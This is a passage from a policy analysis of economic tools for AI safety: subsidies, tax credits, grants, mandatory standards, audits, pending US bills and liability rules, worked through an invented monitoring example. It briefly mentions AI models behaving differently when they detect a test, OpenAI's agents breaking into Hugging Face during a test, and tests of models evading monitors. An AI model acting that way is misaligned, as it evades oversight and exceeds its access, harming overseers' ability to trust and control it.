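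This policy would also concentrate a great deal of power in the winning company. Customers who disliked its safety record would have nowhere else to go, so it would lose one of its ordinary reasons to be careful. A government that relied on its models might find it hard to threaten to withdraw the subsidy.

If safety gets much harder as performance rises, it is usually better to give a moderate subsidy, such as half-price computing, to the leader than to a weaker rival. The leader then feels less pressure to hurry. But if safety gets harder very quickly, it may be best to subsidize nobody.

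Helping the more cautious developer can backfire too. Its rival may take more risks to keep up, and may cut more corners than the cautious developer would have if the rival had received the money. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the cautious developer is reliably better only if its rival thinks safety is extremely easy by comparison, and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

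In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety, and thinks a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The condition matters because an unconditional gift of $25 million a year wouldn't change the decision of the company in the invented example. Monitoring would still cost it $40 million and bring in $15 million, so it would keep the gift and choose not to monitor.

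### Paying the provider or the firms that use its model

For everyday errors, the best company to subsidise may depend on who already does the safety training. In the supply chain Tsoy describes, several travel agencies build chatbots on one provider's model. If the agencies already do some safety training, subsidising them makes the chatbots safer. Subsidising the provider leads it to do more training, but the agencies then do less, and the total stays the same.

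The amount of safety data behind each chatbot is proportional to

(1 ÷ cost of the agencies' data)^(1 ÷ (1 + β)),

where β measures how quickly accidents fall as the data grows. With β at 0.5, a 25% subsidy would increase the data by about 21% and cut the cost of accidents per booking by about 9%.

If the provider has trained the model so thoroughly that the agencies do nothing further, the subsidy should go to the provider. This could also fix the bargaining problem. A provider would refuse to spend $10 million on training that would save four agencies $4 million each if it received only $8 million in extra fees. A 25% subsidy would reduce its cost to $7.5 million, so it would do the training. The government could recover its $2.5 million by charging each agency $625,000, and each would still be better off by nearly $1.4 million. Tsoy likewise suggests funding part of a provider subsidy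 by taxing the companies that benefit.

These results don't extend to catastrophes, where a subsidy would have to supply much more of a company's reason to act.

### A 25% credit for safety research

In *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25% federal tax credit for AI companies' safety research. Its main example of a company cutting safety work is OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later.

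The credit would cover research on security, alignment, robustness, transparency, governance, privacy, fairness, and how people and AI work together. A company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish the findings with any dangerous details removed, and maintain a public plan for managing the risks of its models. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

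The publication rule is valuable because it lets other developers use the research and lets outsiders check what taxpayers bought. The required plan would probably change less at the largest developers, since several already publish one and can rewrite it.

The size of the credit is less clear than the headline rate suggests. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a company with $1 billion of profit that spends $40 million on qualifying research. The example exempts $10 million of profit from tax, equal to 25% of the research spending. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, this saves the company only $2.1 million, or about 5% of that spending. An ordinary 25% credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

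The rule about increasing spending also needs more detail. It could mean that a company gets 25% of all its qualifying spending in any year when the total rises, or 25% of the increase alone. These give very different results for a company that spent nothing on safety research before the first year:

| Year | Qualifying spending | Credit on all spending if it rises | Credit on the increase alone |
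|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $41 million | $10.25 million | $0.25 million |

If the credit covers all spending, spending an extra $1 million in the third year earns the company more than $10 million. The company would do better to raise its budget slightly each year than to make one large increase. If the credit covers only the increase, the third year's payment is small. Either way, a company that keeps doing the same valuable work at the same cost gets nothing after the first year.

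Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported in March that the group was about to press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget bill. The credit didn't become law. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) lists four federal research credits, none specifically for AI safety. The 2025 law again let companies deduct research costs immediately, which makes safety research cheaper but also research on more capable models.

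In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits, but not for a tax credit. They wrote that transparency under voluntary agreements is inadequate without binding standards.

### Tax breaks for buyers and for careful developers

The law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article, propose three uses of the tax system:

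- a credit for AI safety research;
- tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products;
- recovery of tax benefits from unsafe developers, with the money going to public safety work.

A 2025 draft, described in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also included escalating tax penalties for developers that failed to meet safety standards. According to a review by the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, the draft raises concerns that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge AI safety and that companies could move abroad to avoid penalties.

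Taking back tax benefits would punish some careless companies, but it would do little to make companies more afraid of causing a catastrophe. A $20 billion accident would already bankrupt the company in the invented example, so the government would be competing with the victims for whatever assets remained.

A tax credit for buyers could do more. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) gives the example of a 10% credit for businesses that buy AI services with a safety certificate. Suppose the company in the invented example has $300 million in annual sales, and a certificate requires the monitoring. The credit would save its customers $30 million a year, so the company could charge up to that much more without becoming a worse deal than an uncertified rival. That would cover the $25 million it needs to accept monitoring, unless the rival cut its prices. If monitoring also cost the company $30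 million in lost customers, the credit would have to be about 18%.

A buyer credit can also reach foreign developers that sell to American customers. Arbel compares it to tax breaks for efficient appliances and says those led manufacturers in Korea and Japan to redesign their products for the American market. But it is far easier to measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses than to test whether a model would deceive its developer. Arbel suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year.

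The public cost could be high. If all of Anthropic's customers qualified for a 10% credit, the government would pay about $6.7 billion a year at the company's recent rate of sales. Cheaper AI would also encourage people to use more of it, which could offset some of the safety gain.

### Government contracts and public recognition

Arbel calls this approach "catalytic regulation", meaning rewards that encourage companies to compete on safety. Besides tax credits, Arbel proposes an AI Safety Charter for developers with strong safety records. They would get priority for federal contracts, quicker security clearances, simpler regulatory procedures and access to government data for safety research.

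A government contract that required monitoring could change the decision in the invented example if it brought in at least $25 million of profit a year. The research on workplace injuries offers some support for this idea, since companies with many government contracts seemed less willing to sacrifice safety to meet earnings targets.

But government buyers don't always want more safeguards, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. Arbel cites the dispute to show how much federal purchasing matters to AI companies, but it also shows that a government can use its purchasing power to make a developer less cautious. A purchasing scheme for safety would need rules to stop agencies from waiving safeguards whenever they became inconvenient.

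Arbel also proposes public recognition, including a presidential medal and a safety leaderboard. Arbel notes that worksites in a federal recognition programme for safety have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. This may be partly because safer worksites are more likely to apply and qualify. Arbel thinks companies couldn't easily fake prestige. But some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, which would seriously weaken a leaderboard based on tests.

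When Arbel made these proposals in April 2026, one of the main arguments for them was that American politicians were reluctant to pass mandatory rules. That argument is now weaker. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that 91% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI. The economic arguments for rewards remain, but supporters can no longer assume that rewards are the only policy Congress might accept.

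### Grants and public research funds

Grants can fund researchers who would not delay a product or lose a competitive lead by working on safety. In December 2025 Representative Kevin Kiley introduced H.R. 6402, which would have the National Academy of Sciences write principles for AI research and design a grant programme for safer AI. The Academy would have a year to send Congress a budget and a plan for awarding the grants, but Congress would still have to fund them.

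Congress.wiki, a site that tracks legislation, showed no progress on the bill as of May 2026. The bill will expire if it hasn't passed by the time a new Congress convenes in January 2027.

Britain has gone further. In 2025 its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic spends roughly that much on computing in half a day, so the fund can support promising ideas but can't pay for safety work at a frontier developer.

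The Congressional Research Service cites evidence that government research, at least outside defence, produces higher returns for society than private research. A public fund can choose the projects with the widest benefits, whereas companies choose the most profitable ones. But Haykel argues for subsidising the leading developers because they have the money, expertise and access to the newest models. Public funds would be more useful if the developers also gave outside researchers access to those models.

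### What earlier subsidies achieved

The general US research tax credit shows how hard it is to pay only for additional research. Companies choose between headline rates of 20% and 14%, but the Congressional Research Service estimates that an extra dollar of research earns an average credit of 8.2 cents.

Much of the difference comes from attempts to reward new spending. The 14% version of the credit applies to research spending above half the company's average for the previous three years. Spending more now raises that average for the next three years, which reduces the credit in each of them. Despite these rules, the Congressional Research Service finds that the credit is no better at targeting additional research than a flat credit.

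The credit seems to cause some extra research. Estimates of the increase range from 8.6% to 34.3%, depending on how strongly companies respond to lower costs. The table applies these estimates to a case where companies would have spent $100 million without the credit and the government pays an average of 8.2%.

| | Weak response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Research with the credit | $108.6 million | $134.3 million |
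| Additional research | $8.6 million | $34.3 million |
| Cost to the government | $8.9 million | $11 million |
| Share that would have happened anyway | 92% | 74% |

A credit can therefore be worthwhile even if most of the money goes to research that would have happened without it. On the stronger estimate, each public dollar produces about three dollars of additional research. Some of this increase may be higher pay rather than more work, because wages make up about 70% of qualifying spending. That could be a particular problem in AI safety if several companies are competing for few experts.

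These estimates describe companies with many possible projects, some of which are nearly profitable, so a small credit makes a few more worth doing. The monitoring in the invented example is far from profitable for the company, so an 8.2% credit would have no effect.

American payments for electronic health records are a better comparison for monitoring, because they rewarded hospitals and doctors for using a technology. A 2009 law offered them bonuses for using certified record systems in specified ways, and later penalised many that didn't. The health researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that could receive the bonuses with those that couldn't. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the programme and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, yearly growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

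The comparison suggests that the programme increased adoption by about eight percentage points a year, though the two groups included different kinds of hospital. It doesn't show how much patients benefited. A similar payment for AI monitoring could make monitoring common, but under a poor standard, firms would install many cheap monitors that catch very little.

### Capability research with a safety label

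A company can claim a safety credit more cheaply by relabelling existing work than by doing new research. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research and reclassifies 4% of that spending as safety work could claim $10 million under a 25% credit without changing any of its projects. The requirement to increase spending wouldn't necessarily stop this, because the company could relabel a little more each year.

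Some overlap between safety work and commercial work is unavoidable. Research that makes a coding agent follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and sales. The list of eligible work also includes robustness and human-AI cooperation, which matter to ordinary customers too. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests closely track a model's general abilities, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher score reflects safety work.

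Arbel replies that companies already have ample reason to fund capability research, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would make little economic sense and could damage their reputation. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a credit would greatly increase capability research, but a weaker one to relabelling, which needs only a generous interpretation of the tax rules. Even if companies did no additional capability research, the government could spend a lot of money on work they had already planned.

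Narrower definitions would make it harder for companies to claim credits for ordinary product development. A credit could cover tests of whether models can evade their monitors, for example, but exclude general improvements in accuracy. Narotzki's review instead describes an approach in which officials would start with broad categories and refine them as the field develops. Broad categories avoid excluding useful new ideas, but they also give companies more room to claim ordinary work.

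### Companies and costs that a research credit misses

A tax credit is worth less to a company with no taxable profit. A company can't get the general research credit as a cash refund, but it can save an unused credit for up to 20 years. At a discount rate of 15%, a $10 million credit that a developer can't use for five years is worth about $5 million today. Some small start-ups can use part of the credit against payroll taxes, but the limits are far below what a large AI developer spends.

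Some of the companies with the most reason to cut corners may not benefit from the tax credit. A start-up running out of money, for example, may not make a profit soon enough to use it. Haykel suggests letting unprofitable companies receive the credit as cash or sell it. Cash would help more quickly than a sale, and a buyer would want a discount. Grants and government contracts avoid the problem because companies don't need a profit to benefit from them.

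Many safety costs also aren't for research. The general research tax credit covers researchers' pay and rented computing time, but usually not the purchase of chips. It excludes research done after commercial production begins and studies for routine quality control. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation also focuses on research. Either credit could help a company pay to design a monitor, but not to run it every day.

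Suppose research accounts for $5 million of the $40 million yearly cost in the invented example. A 25% credit on research would save the company $1.25 million. The company would still decline to run the monitor, because it would pay $38.75 million for a benefit of $15 million. An operating subsidy would have to cover the staff and computing power that keep the monitor running, with checks that the company hadn't switched the monitor off or started ignoring its warnings.

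Research can still solve the problem indirectly by making monitoring cheaper. If a one-time $100 million public research programme cut the yearly cost in the example to $14 million, the company would no longer need a subsidy. The programme would cost as much as four years of $25 million subsidies to a single company, and other companies could use the results.

Cheaper monitoring would not be enough if it still slowed releases. If the company lost $30 million in profit as a result, even the $14 million monitor would cost it $44 million in total, for a benefit of $15 million.

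### Faster progress in safety research

Better safety research can also lead competing developers to move faster. Gan tests this in the model of three labs that face a 75% chance of catastrophe while racing. Making a month of safety research produce 25% more knowledge would reduce that chance to 63% if the labs kept their original pace. But they increase the share of computing power they use for capability from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

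| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at the original pace | Chance after labs change pace | Safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | 75% | 75% | None |
| 25% higher | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Doubled | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The labs speed up because another month of delay now prevents less danger, while releasing earlier still improves their chance of commercial leadership as much as before. When productivity doubles, they spend 95% of their computing power on capability. This is the most the model allows, which limits how much more of the safety gain they can lose.

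The exact percentages depend on Gan's invented scenario, in which safety research keeps about two-thirds to three-quarters of its benefit during a race. Doubling the productivity of safety research still leaves a 44% chance of catastrophe, while a shared rule on speed lowers it to 6% without any improvement in research.

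## Mandatory safety standards and audits

If the law requires every company to monitor its systems, no company loses customers by being the only one that does. In the invented example, a company that monitors alone spends $40 million a year on it and loses another $30 million in profit to its rival, for a benefit of $15 million. If the rival has to monitor too, neither takes customers from the other, and the company's cost falls from $70 million to $40 million.

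The company would still rather not monitor, because $40 million is more than $15 million. The law leaves the company's owners $25 million a year worse off and people outside the company $45 million better off, so society gains a net $20 million. A subsidy could produce the same monitoring, but taxpayers, rather than the owners, would cover the $25 million.

Companies would also have an incentive to break the law. A company that secretly stopped monitoring while its rival obeyed would save $25 million and could win $30 million of profit from the rival's customers. To deter this, the expected penalty must exceed $55 million a year. That requires a fine of more than $110 million if inspectors catch half of all cheats each year, or more than $550 million if they catch a tenth.

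If a safety standard is mandatory, a company that takes time to meet it doesn't lose its lead to competitors covered by the same law, but it can still lose it to those that aren't. Governments can deal with much of this problem by applying the standard to every company that sells in their market, wherever it is based. That still leaves out foreign developers that sell only in other markets or use a dangerous model only internally.

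### When a weak rule lowers safety

A standard can also change how companies in a supply chain divide the work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a provider that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as healthcare. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the provider's model, the specialist's finished product, or both.
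2. The provider invests in the model's safety and performance, or stays out of the market.
3. The specialist adds more of each, or stays out.
4. The two companies split the revenue in fixed proportions.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each point of safety in the finished product brings in $2 million, which two companies split equally. Adding x points costs a company $(x²/20) million, so each point costs more than the one before. With no rule, each company adds 10 points, because an eleventh would cost it $1.05 million and bring it only $1 million.

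The finished product then scores 20. A required minimum of 16 is below that score, but it still changes the provider's incentives. The specialist must now reach 16 even if the provider does no safety work, so the provider can skip that work and make $16 million instead of $15 million.

| Rule | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final score | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
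| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | $15 million | $15 million |
| Product must score 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | $16 million | $3.2 million |
| Model must score 15 | 15 | 10 | 25 | $13.75 million | $20 million |
| Model must score 15 and product 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |

Laufer and colleagues prove that this kind of backfiring occurs in a broad class of cases where costs rise with the square of the effort, as they do here. It can happen whether the rule covers the specialist alone or both companies, but only if the required level is no higher than the one companies would have reached anyway. A rule that covers only the provider can't backfire in the model, because the specialist moves last and has nobody to leave the work to.

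In the last row of the table, a stronger rule helps both companies. Each point of safety earns the two companies $2 million in total, but the one that pays for it receives only half, so without a rule both invest too little in safety. The provider can afford to do more once it knows that the specialist must do more too. Laufer and colleagues note that this result could also be read as a fault in the fixed revenue split. A better contract might achieve the same result without a regulator.

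In Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbot provider, a minimum standard for either the provider or the agencies increases investment in safety rather than backfiring. Laufer and colleagues reach a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their using simpler costs and leaving out competition and bargaining.

How costs rise affects whether others make up the difference when the provider does less. In the example above, each further point is more expensive than the last, so a specialist that starts 10 points lower also finishes 10 points lower unless a rule stops it. For Tsoy's agencies, another batch of safety data costs the same however much they have already bought, so they make up whatever the provider leaves out, and a minimum below the total they already wanted has no effect.

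Bargaining also makes it harder for the provider to leave safety work to others. In the example, the provider keeps half the revenue even if it does nothing for safety. Tsoy's provider instead negotiates its fee after choosing how much to train the model, and an agency that must spend heavily on safety will pay less for access. The provider therefore bears part of any cost it passes on.

Nobody has tested either model on real companies. A small business usually pays a provider's list price, which doesn't drop when the business has to do more safety work, so requiring that work seems more likely to backfire there than at a large bank that can negotiate. But a minimum standard for the provider raises safety in both models. It also suits dangers such as hacking skill, which a downstream firm can't easily remove from an AI model that someone else trained. Tsoy warns that a strict standard would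 reduce profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

### Requiring more safety work during a race

Companies can also respond to a safety rule by speeding up development. Gan tests a rule that requires each of three racing labs to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%, leaving no computing power to serve customers.

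By Gan's formulas, five times the safety spending would have cut the chance of disaster to about 46% if the labs had kept their original pace, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. But most of the remaining danger comes from the original pace itself, which the rule gives no lab a reason to slow. With the same safety spending and a coordinated pace, the chance would be 4.1%.

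A government could limit the danger directly instead of setting a budget. In the worked example from which Gan took the 75% figure, the AI Futures Project also imagines that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The forecasters judged that this would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%, though that figure is a guess. Under a cap, a lab that wanted to go faster would first have to become safer. How well the cap works would depend on how accurate the assessors' estimates are.

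### Slower adoption while people learn about the harm

The labs in Gan's model know how dangerous their race is, but governments usually don't know how dangerous a new technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue that this is a reason to adopt it gradually. In their model, the technology makes every sector that uses it more productive but may turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the risk over time, and some sectors can't go back to the old technology once the harm appears. The best policy usually starts with limited use and speeds up adoption as the years pass without evidence of harm.

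Suppose an AI system would be worth $50 million a year to a country's hospitals. There is a one-in-five chance that it is dangerous and would do $200 million of harm a year, and hospitals that adopt it can't switch back. A year of use in any one hospital would show whether it is dangerous.

If every hospital adopts the system now, the expected gain is $10 million a year, or $100 million over ten years. If only a tenth of them start, the expected gain in the first year is $1 million. After that, there is an 80% chance that all the hospitals can safely use it and gain $50 million a year, and a 20% chance that the early adopters are stuck with a net loss of $15 million a year and the other hospitals stay away. The expected gain from the gradual approach is about $334 million over ten years, before discounting.

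Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption if the possible harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. This is because a more powerful system then does more damage in places that can't abandon it.

One rule for the whole economy helps but is generally not enough, because AI could do more harm in some sectors than in others. A regulator might let travel agencies use an AI system immediately but keep it out of power grids for several years.

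Waiting is useful only if people learn something. A year of use in a few hospitals could reveal frequent prescription mistakes. But if a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, a regulator would learn very little about it from a decade without one. Limits on where businesses may use AI also wouldn't cover accidents at the developer, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

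### Laws in force and bills in Congress

American states have so far mostly required disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Of the three, only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any still pending in January will expire.

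*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that go further than the state laws. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with existing laws. The details of the FRONTIER Act come from its July text, which one of its sponsors has since revised.

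| Law or proposal | What developers must do | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the highest-risk general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53, in force | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
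| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Admit government evaluators and meet federal safety standards | Civil penalties; a blocked release; liability for a model's unintended actions against others |
| MONITOR Act, a Senate bill | Get approval before releasing an advanced model, with checks by independent verifiers | No release without approval |
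| FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Publish and follow a framework and hire a yearly auditor; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders |

The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act doesn't specify the amount of its fines (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty.

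Suppose each law required the monitoring in the invented example, and the company has sales of $300 million a year. It would obey only if it expected a penalty of at least $55 million. California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation. In Europe the maximum fine would be €15 million, because the cap is the higher of that amount and 3% of sales. The company would make more money by paying either fine than by obeying, as long as it could keep selling.

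If courts imposed the maximum penalty, a year of violations under the FRONTIER Act would cost a company $365 million, which is enough to deter it if it has at least a 15% chance of being caught. A 2025 Senate bill would instead have set a minimum penalty of $1 million a day for companies that refused to take part in federal testing, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

Percentage fines have more effect on large companies. At Anthropic's recent revenue of about $67 billion a year, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion. A blocked release could also be expensive for a company that size, and that cost doesn't depend on what fine a court considers right.

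Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the speed of AI development. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities or the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers address the weakness that Gan found in a required safety budget.

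The bill would also have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which is as long as the takeoff period in Gan's scenario. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, though earlier drafts would have. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a House draft from June that would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that also overrode state laws.

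California may soon go further than Congress. In December, its legislators introduced bills on AI that improves itself and on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that one proposal would station independent auditors inside the companies.

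### How safe is safe enough

A safety standard has to define acceptable risk. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a type the bill lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Under the bill, a developer has reduced this risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

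This test would stop the unmonitored product in the invented example, which earns $60 million a year and does an expected $100 million of harm. But if the product were worth $200 million, it would pass without monitoring, even though monitoring would prevent $60 million of harm for $40 million. The test checks whether society is better off with the product than without it. A more useful test would check whether another precaution is worth its cost.

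The regulator might fix this through detailed requirements, but it would need good estimates of how much each precaution reduces the risk, and nobody currently has them.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it meets a stated standard. Governments can use one to make a mandate easier to accept, or to reward companies that follow a voluntary standard.

In the invented example, complete protection from lawsuits would raise the value of monitoring to the company from $15 million to $25 million a year, as a negligence rule would. That is still less than the $40 million cost, so a safe harbour alone wouldn't change the company's decision, and accident victims would lose an expected $10 million a year in compensation.

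The company would also have no financial reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose it could halve the remaining 0.2% risk for another $3 million a year. Without the safe harbour, it would buy the extra protection, because the lower risk would save it $5 million. The safe harbour removes that saving, so the company would refuse, even though the protection would prevent an expected $20 million of harm.

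A narrower safe harbour avoids much of this problem. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that follows the official technical standards is presumed to meet the duties those standards cover. Until such standards exist, it can show compliance by following an approved code of practice. This protects a careful company from disputes with the regulator, but people it harms can still bring claims.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a policy blueprint, also favours liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor". It argues that liability would back the other obligations with consequences, but that the blueprint has not done the hard work of writing a usable standard.

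### Compliance costs and protection for large companies

Much of the cost of testing is fixed, so a rule can burden a small developer far more than a large one. The $40 million monitoring bill is about 13% of sales for the company with $300 million in revenue, but it would be 0.06% for Anthropic.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act therefore puts its heavier duties on bigger companies. A developer has to publish a framework and hire an auditor only if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending have to be assessed by a licensed verifier. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, one supporter praised the bill for sparing "smaller innovators" unnecessary red tape.

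The revenue condition would exempt a start-up that had spent $5 billion on training but sold almost nothing from the framework and audit duties, even if its model were the most dangerous in the world. Such a start-up might also be short of cash and in a hurry. A threshold based on spending or on the model's abilities would be safer.

Large developers' support for regulation deserves some suspicion. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, is glad that the biggest companies are "clamoring for regulation" and wants the law to require independent monitors at all companies. Such a law would cost the biggest companies relatively little and could keep out newcomers who can't afford to comply.

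Keeping newcomers out isn't necessarily bad for safety, since fewer competitors take fewer risks in several of the race models. But the companies that remain can charge more and may gain influence over the people who regulate them. If lawmakers want fewer developers, they should probably decide that openly instead of reducing the number through paperwork.

### Audits that change nothing

If an audit only checks whether a company follows its own rules, the company could pass by promising very little. The FRONTIER Act would have the regulator set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so the value of the yearly audits would depend heavily on how demanding those requirements are.

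The developer would also choose and pay its auditor, which gives an auditor that wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. Car inspection stations face a similar incentive, and studies by Bennett and colleagues in New York and Barahona and colleagues in Chile both found that stations passed more cars when a competing station was nearby. The July text bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the auditor would still have a reason to please the developer.

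Licensed verifiers would face stronger discipline. They would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored, which would give it a good reason to report faults.

The threat is weakest for rare disasters. At the accident rate in the invented example, a verifier that wrongly approved ten unmonitored companies for ten years would have about a 61% chance of seeing no accident. Regulators would therefore need to check verifiers' work before anything went wrong, perhaps by having a second team repeat some of the tests.

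The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, who don't need to win business from developers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs and that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one run by a new private industry. But it warns that an approval requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An overworked agency might approve models it had barely examined, or delay all of them. If it delayed every developer equally, none would fall behind the others, but customers would wait longer for useful products.

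### Rules that age

Any detailed list of tests will soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Its regulator would review the framework requirements every year and could revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This is more flexible than writing the tests into law, but a regulator under pressure from developers could use that flexibility to weaken the tests.

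The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it allows the regulator to raise that threshold but not lower it. Raising it makes sense if ordinary, harmless models grow past the limit. But training methods are becoming more efficient, so a future model below the threshold could be as dangerous as those above it today. The regulator could not cover that model unless Congress passed a new law.

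## Liability and insurance

Under a liability rule, each company chooses its own precautions and pays if its product hurts someone, so the rule doesn't need a list of tests that will go out of date. A company that expects to pay for an accident will take the cost into account beforehand. If the company in the invented example had to pay the full $20 billion cost of the accident, monitoring would save it an expected $60 million a year.

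### Strict liability and negligence

The $60 million figure is based on strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, rather than negligence, which makes it pay only if it was careless. The table compares the two rules for a company that can pay the full $20 billion, on the assumption that courts accept the monitoring as enough care.

| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
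| Value of monitoring to the company | $60 million | $100 million |
| Monitoring costs $40 million | Monitors | Monitors |
| Monitoring also loses $30 million of profit to a rival | Doesn't monitor | Monitors |
| Product would earn $60 million before these costs, with no rival | Keeps it off the market | Releases it with monitoring |

Under a negligence rule, a company that monitors owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and avoiding that liability outweighs the lead it loses by monitoring. But the rule also lets the company profit from a product that does more harm than good. The company earns $60 million, spends $40 million on monitoring and keeps $20 million, while other people bear $40 million of expected harm.

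The advantage of negligence also depends on what courts consider careful. In principle, they weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, but Trout notes that in practice they mostly compare a company with the best practice in its industry. If no developer monitors its models, courts may consider a company careful enough without monitoring, so it would owe nothing and gain nothing by starting to monitor.

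Strict liability avoids that problem, and without rivals it makes monitoring worthwhile once the company would bear about $13.3 billion of the loss. But it can't make up for the lost lead, because even under full liability monitoring would cost the company $70 million and bring a benefit of only $60 million. A 25% subsidy would cut the monitoring bill by $10 million, making the cost equal to the benefit, so a slightly larger subsidy would change the company's decision. The subsidy would achieve little without the liability, because a company with only $5 billion at stake would still give up $60 million to gain $15 million.

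The law professor Gabriel Weil favours strict liability, arguing that the law should treat building frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite (Noema, *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*). If courts won't do this, state legislatures could instruct them to.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would also apply strict liability, but only to a narrow class of catastrophes and near-catastrophes, and would make the developer the only company that pays. Trout reasons that users can do less to prevent harm as AI systems act more independently. Downstream firms might then have less legal reason to be careful with the most dangerous uses.

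### Weil's charge for near misses

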